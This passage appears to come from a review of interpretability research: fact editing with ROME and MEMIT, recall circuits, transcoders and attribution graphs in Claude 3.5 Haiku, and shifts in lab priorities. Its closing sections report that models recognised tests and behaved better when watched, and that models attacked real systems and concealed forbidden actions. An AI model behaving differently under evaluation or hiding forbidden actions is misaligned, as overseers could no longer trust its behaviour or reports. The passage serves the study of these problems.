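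ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from its failure at that layer. This makes the 94.7% less impressive and leaves little variance for tracing to explain. But tracing did hardly better on paraphrases of the edited prompt, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Tracing also didn't help with the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

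### Five kinds of edit

Tracing might still be useful for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, so Hase and colleagues compared five editing problems. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". It shows the percentage of variance in edit success that the layer explains, and the percentage points tracing adds, for ROME and for constrained fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers.

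| Problem | Goal | ROME: layer | Tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer | Tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
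| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

Tracing helps most with fact forcing, and only when the edit uses fine-tuning. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it closely resembles tracing because both start from a noisy subject and aim to recover the right answer. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer works better than using tracing results to choose the layer.

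### What tracing may be measuring

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing involve different questions, though they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know which weights to change to get a different answer, and these could be different places. On this view, a successful edit is not evidence that tracing found the right layer, which weakens the strongest argument for the original account of fact storage.

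They also suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream and later attention heads read the total. An edit could then succeed by adding a stronger signal for the new fact without removing the old one. They still found this surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

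Tracing might also identify broader patterns correctly. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The comparison by layer did not test the choice of token or whether MLP layers are better to edit than attention layers. It also covered only short English prompts and two models, GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL.

### Facts as sums

Later work on recall makes it easier to see how an edit could override a fact stored elsewhere. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four mechanisms that each raise the logit of "Italy":

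- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, such as Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last token promote many countries, whatever the subject is.

The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation support it. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6 on its own.

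The heads were identified by splitting each head's direct contribution to the logits by the token it came from. A subject head gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject as from the relation, and the reverse holds for a relation head. Some subject heads promote "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. In the account by Geva and colleagues, by contrast, heads use the relation to extract the relevant attribute. Patching the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject.

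The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as known if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Briefer checks found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but the relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models. If recall sums contributions from several components in this way, there may be no single component that holds the fact, and an edit only has to outweigh the other contributions.

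### Inside the early MLP layers

The early MLP layers seem to supply the information that the subject heads read. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, tried to explain those layers neuron by neuron in a series of posts called "Fact Finding". They studied how Pythia-2.8B determines whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced this part of the model to five MLP layers, which take in a first name and a surname and identify the right sport 86% of the time.

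The layers can't simply add up evidence from the two names. If "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" each added some evidence for basketball, the model would also conclude that Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play it. The simplest alternative is a neuron that detects a particular combination:

activation = ReLU(m + j − 1)

Here m is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Only "Michael Jordan" activates the neuron, which could then write all the facts the model stores about him into the residual stream.

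This hypothesis failed three tests. It implies that the five layers work independently, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. It also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about Jordan. Across nine such facts, the effects of removing individual neurons were almost uncorrelated, apart from two facts that were both years. For the third test, the researchers measured how far a neuron responds to the combination rather than to either name:

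excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(other first name, Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) + A(neither name)

where A is the neuron's average activation. The excess is 0 if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names and 1 for the detector above. Among neurons that directly affect the sport the model predicts, typically only about 23% of the excess came from the neuron's own non-linear function. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

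Their second hypothesis was that the first few layers turn each name into an almost random code, which later layers look up. A probe should then be unable to read the sport until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which a random code would not explain. A weaker version of the hypothesis may be true, since the early layers do make the representation of a full name much less like the sum of its parts.

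The researchers found one fairly interpretable neuron, which was more active for baseball players. Replacing the neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". They considered their attempt at a full explanation mostly a failure.

There may not be much of an explanation to find. A network can learn the rule for addition, but it has to memorise each athlete's sport because knowing one is little help in predicting another. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They instead construct MLP layers that store chosen facts.

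### Thousands of edits at once

Editing a fact doesn't require fully explaining how the model stores it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to many facts at once with MEMIT, a method that edits several MLP layers instead of one. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 because causal tracing suggested that this whole range contributes to recall.

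ROME makes a layer return exactly the desired value for one new key. MEMIT instead looks for the matrix that best fits all the old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of V₁ their desired values, the best matrix Ŵ satisfies

Ŵ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ, as in ROME, summarises the old keys. The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ, and substituting this gives the change:

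Ŵ − W = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT trades off accuracy on the new facts against accuracy on the old ones. For a single new key k, the output moves only a/(1 + a) of the way to the desired value, where a = kᵀC⁻¹k. For the new key (1, 1) in the earlier ROME example, a is 1.01, so the output moves about halfway. In practice, a setting controls how much weight the old keys get. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest.

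Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MEMIT made all its edits together, while ROME made them one after another.

| Scores (%) after 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
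| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's scores match what guessing between the two answers would produce, and its performance had begun to decline by 32 edits. Fine-tuning has high efficacy, but the fine-tuned model's text had broken down into repetition. MEMIT succeeds at a larger size, with a loss of about 10 points in specificity. However, like ROME's earlier scores, its results don't show what the model writes.

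### Do edited models give the new answer?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits correct mistakes in ordinary question answering. They applied six editing methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, restoring the original model before each edit. Edited versions of Llama-2-7B-chat correctly answered an average of 38.5% of the questions the original had got wrong, whereas editing studies typically report about 96%. The average includes one method that scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

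Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts each next word. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model sees "Wilhelm Conrad" even if it would have begun with another name. The usual test also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids step by step on 3,000 questions for Llama-3-8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

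| Success rate (%) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| An AI judge marks the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop comes at the end. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Other models gave the right answer and then added something false. In these cases the edit changed the fact, but the answer was still unusable. The results are therefore stronger evidence against editing as a tool than against the idea that an MLP layer can hold a new fact.

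*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for three newer methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best, AlphaEdit, scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. Even the unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, compared with 18.1% without it.

They then asked the edited models to choose between the old answer, the new one and sometimes a third option, "uncertain". The models chose the new answer much less often than expected from the usual scores. Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits often change what a model writes without replacing the old belief. This would fit an edit that outweighs the old fact instead of deleting it. However, a multiple-choice question puts the old answer in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to choose it.

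### Consequences of an edit

If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in another city, the model's answers to related questions should change too. Researchers call this portability. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) include aliases, causal relationships and reversed relations in their test of portability, and note that many earlier studies did not test it. Some related questions require the model to recall one fact and use it to find another, a process researchers have traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

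MEMIT's edits, like ROME's, work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The recall mechanisms in Pythia suggest a reason. The model builds a representation of Tim Cook from the tokens of his name, and attention heads extract "Apple" from it. Nothing in this pathway leads from "Apple" back to "Tim Cook", so changing it has no obvious effect on the answer to the reverse question. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

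Ren and colleagues also compared editing with a simple alternative that retrieves the updated information as needed and leaves the weights unchanged. Retrieval did better than every parameter-editing method in all the conditions they tested.

### One edit after another

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but people who maintain a model would need to make corrections as they come up. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models gave the right answer more than 0.2% of the time. A constrained form of fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5%. MEMIT worked better when it made all 1,000 edits together, but in Llama-3-8B no method reached 30% at any batch size tested.

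Later edits undo earlier ones, are less effective, and change other facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that specificity in GPT-J declines steadily as MEMIT edits accumulate. ROME edits keep working until the model suddenly collapses.

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activations by c along a direction whose normal size is s, the relative change is |c|/s, which can be very large when s is tiny. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as large as the weakest. This explains why a small edit can cause a large relative distortion. It doesn't show that the model uses the weak directions, and Ren and colleagues explicitly don't assume that it does.

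Standard editing tests can miss severe damage to a model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. Three combinations fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while still passing every test of the edited facts. Damage can also occur without a change in MMLU score. A cautious form of fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score the same to four decimal places, but the model became worse at deciding when to trust a document over its own memory, even on facts that Anand had not edited. Random weight changes of the same size had much less effect.

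Some newer methods do better, at least for a while. One, in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), outperformed two methods designed for repeated edits over the first 20 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method in *ManiEdit* (2026) kept accuracy on three language tasks close to the original as edits accumulated, while accuracy collapsed with other methods. But Anand's results suggest that three such tasks are too few to show that the model is undamaged. The problem also remains in newer models that process images as well as text. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply by 50 edits, and at 250 it was close to zero for two methods in both Qwen3-VL models tested.

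### What held up in larger models

The rough division of roles between MLP and attention layers has held up best across models. When Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J, MLP layers again mattered most at the subject's last token, and attention layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Similar patterns appear in GPT-NeoX and in most of the GPT and LLaMA models tested since. The division is not strict. Early attention layers also matter in Qwen models, and in Pythia the MLP layers at the prompt's last token help promote the answer.

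Research has not supported the claim that a model stores a particular fact in a precise location. Tracing a fact in GPT-J did not predict where to edit it, which already made the claim doubtful. In 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and Qwen models, different sets of layers can produce the same answer, which makes the claim even less plausible. Researchers can find a range of layers where edits usually work, but this is a much weaker result than finding where the model stores a particular fact.

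In practice, editing works for changing which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability, even for 10,000 facts in a 20-billion-parameter model. It is much less reliable when the model has to write a usable answer, apply the new fact elsewhere or handle a long series of corrections. Most of the realistic tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how editing would work in the largest models.

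## Tracing computation inside production models

Researchers who study GPT-2 and similar models usually explain a behaviour in terms of attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. The model's design defines these units, but nothing in training requires each one to do a single job. Most heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, and neurons can also have more than one. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

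The usual explanation is superposition. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Each concept is then spread across many neurons, which it shares with other concepts. If this is right, researchers should look for these directions, called features, and describe circuits in terms of them.

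### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such features. It takes an activation x from the model they are studying and does two things:

1. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations aᵢ, most of which are zero.
2. A decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction dᵢ for each active feature: x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

In its simplest form, training minimises

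‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most features inactive. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is trained to imitate a computation. It receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that Anthropic used on its production model, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

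aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the list of feature activations there, ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output, and the matrices E and D are learned. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Letting features write to many layers makes the results simpler. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer show a seven-step chain in which each Copenhagen feature activates the next. Cross-layer transcoders replace this chain with features in the first layer. But the model may actually work through such a chain, in which case the simpler result misrepresents its computation.

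The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest ones had average reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most probable next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. (These were cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest predictions didn't count.)

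### Building and checking an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of how features affect each other and the output on one prompt. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. They hold both fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add a correction wherever its prediction differs from the real MLP output. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
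3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature s on each later feature t, which is the activation of s multiplied by a weight for the connection from s to t. With attention and normalisation fixed, these effects simply add up to the input of t.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly influence the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
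5. They group features with similar roles by hand, for example several features that all respond to Texas.

After step 2, the output matches the original model's exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it in that model, typically by setting a group of features to the negative of their normal values and checking whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

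Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. This is better evidence for individual connections than for whole graphs. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over the following layers. Some agreement is also automatic, because the usual intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, therefore relies most on changes in the model's actual output.

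### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", its graph contains two main paths. One approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for that combination, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths single out 95.

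Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular combinations lookup table features, and they explain why the model needs such a step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its input is a contribution g from the first number plus a contribution h from the second, and it is active when the total exceeds a threshold. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

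If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A layer of this kind can't go straight from two numbers to their exact sum. (The argument doesn't cover gated MLP layers like Llama's, which multiply two inputs.)

Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 would be the right last digit for 9 + 9, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the 9 instead gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph predicted that the last digit would change, but not its new value.

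The same lookup feature is active in very different texts. In a list of references, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence for a general addition mechanism than more sums in the same format would be. Feucht and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same neurons for questions about months as for ordinary sums.

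Zhou and colleagues found the same split between size and last digit in GPT-2 XL, although their model was fine-tuned on addition and Haiku is a general-purpose model. Many of Haiku's features resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also consider their results compatible with number helices, but some important features, such as one for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

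That doesn't settle whether the model adds using heuristics or a circular representation of numbers. A transcoder has to describe the computation with rarely active features, so it might split a smooth circular representation into many separate pieces. The researchers acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the roughly periodic features may be by-products of a periodic representation.

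### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital features together promote "Austin".

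To test the middle step directly, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on the same question about Oakland and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for capitals, and the model named other state capitals.

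The swap is strong evidence for a real intermediate step, because it changes only the state and the answer changes to match. But the graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut at the same time. Someone who edits the model's facts to move Dallas to another state might leave this shortcut in place, and the model could still favour "Austin".

Recall of a single fact resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues described in Pythia. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku reaches "basketball" through two paths, one that depends on Jordan and one that promotes sports in general. In the 18-layer model, suppressing either path's starting features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

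Haiku also has a possible counterpart to the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Many late features, including one for "Austin", activate just before a particular word and lower that word's score. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure of these features' exact role but suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, as Wang and colleagues had guessed about the heads.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they say cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The results show that a production model can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

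The biggest omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. The method holds these patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph of "John gave a drink to" could therefore show information about Mary arriving at the last word, but not the step that selected Mary over John. The published perturbation experiments on individual graphs also held attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't have revealed that step.

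This gap affected the researchers' own examples. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that features for "opposite" influence the answer partly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect the word mainly affects attention.

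For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to check whether a model is safe. It might expose dangerous reasoning, but failing to find any would be only modest evidence that the model is free of it.

### Are neurons really so tangled?

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped discover polysemantic neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the move to learned features rested on a mistake. Cammarata attributed the untidy neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in the model's architecture and to poor tools. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both.

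Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. These shares depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. That test involved telling activating passages apart from random text, which is much easier than telling them apart from similar passages. The researchers also accept that some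 neurons are polysemantic.

*Media Monitor* also mentions two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's estimate and the neuron results could both be right, because a description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain how millions of neurons together produce an answer. But if neurons are usable units after all, researchers can study a model directly, without the errors that a transcoder introduces.

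### Does this work require access to a company's model?

Building an attribution graph requires the model's weights and activations, so only people with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals could have produced its graphs. Outsiders can apply the method to open-weight models. Ameisen and colleagues published guidance on training cross-layer transcoders, cost estimates for open models and the code for their graph viewer. Training is expensive, but they say single-layer transcoders or even plain neurons also give useful results.

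Researchers outside Anthropic had already found much of the addition result in open models, and they could repeat the Dallas experiment on any open model that answers the question correctly. But they can't check whether Haiku itself works as Anthropic describes.

The best argument that researchers need access to production models comes from behaviour that appears in a particular one. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discusses this case and stresses how important it was to have a model that really behaved this way. Companies' models may also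 differ from open ones in their design. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the new methods for neurons work on models with unpublished architectures, but considers it likely that at least some of the work transfers.

Size is no longer much of a reason to study private models rather than open ones. Chinchilla was a company's private model when Google DeepMind analysed its circuits in 2023, but Cammarata reports results from open models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers can also train an open model to show the behaviour they want to study, such as recognising tests or pursuing a hidden goal, so they know in advance what their analysis should find. Companies also release some of their tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the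 concepts a model represents in its middle layers, with public code and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

Researchers therefore seem to need access to a private model's internals to make claims about what that particular model does, but they need it much less to discover how language models add numbers or recall facts. An open model trained to recognise when it is being tested is only a substitute for one that learned this without deliberate training, because the two may use different mechanisms.

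### The companies' change of priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and listed several obstacles that showed "no signs of going away", including superposition, self-repair and the errors of sparse autoencoders. Models had also begun to reason at length in writing and to use tools, so explaining a single next token covers less of what they do.

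The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a direction calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoder features. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows about a person.

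The team now judges research by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which prompt change will stop a behaviour. The latter task is close to prediction on new inputs, the strictest of the four levels of confirmation. In its statement, the team still describes full explanation as one bet among several. Critics replied that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and are hard to justify in advance by their practical benefits.

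Anthropic announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact. The team now focuses more on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

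Some newer tools don't trace circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to help find cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, but these aren't necessarily true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also released trained versions for popular open models.

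The wider field has not settled on one goal. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues count full explanation and the pragmatic approach as two of six research orientations. The other four are studying how models develop during training, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, having models explain themselves, and automating the research. Barez and colleagues also ask whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and find it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss. One risk they list is false confidence from an incomplete or wrong explanation.
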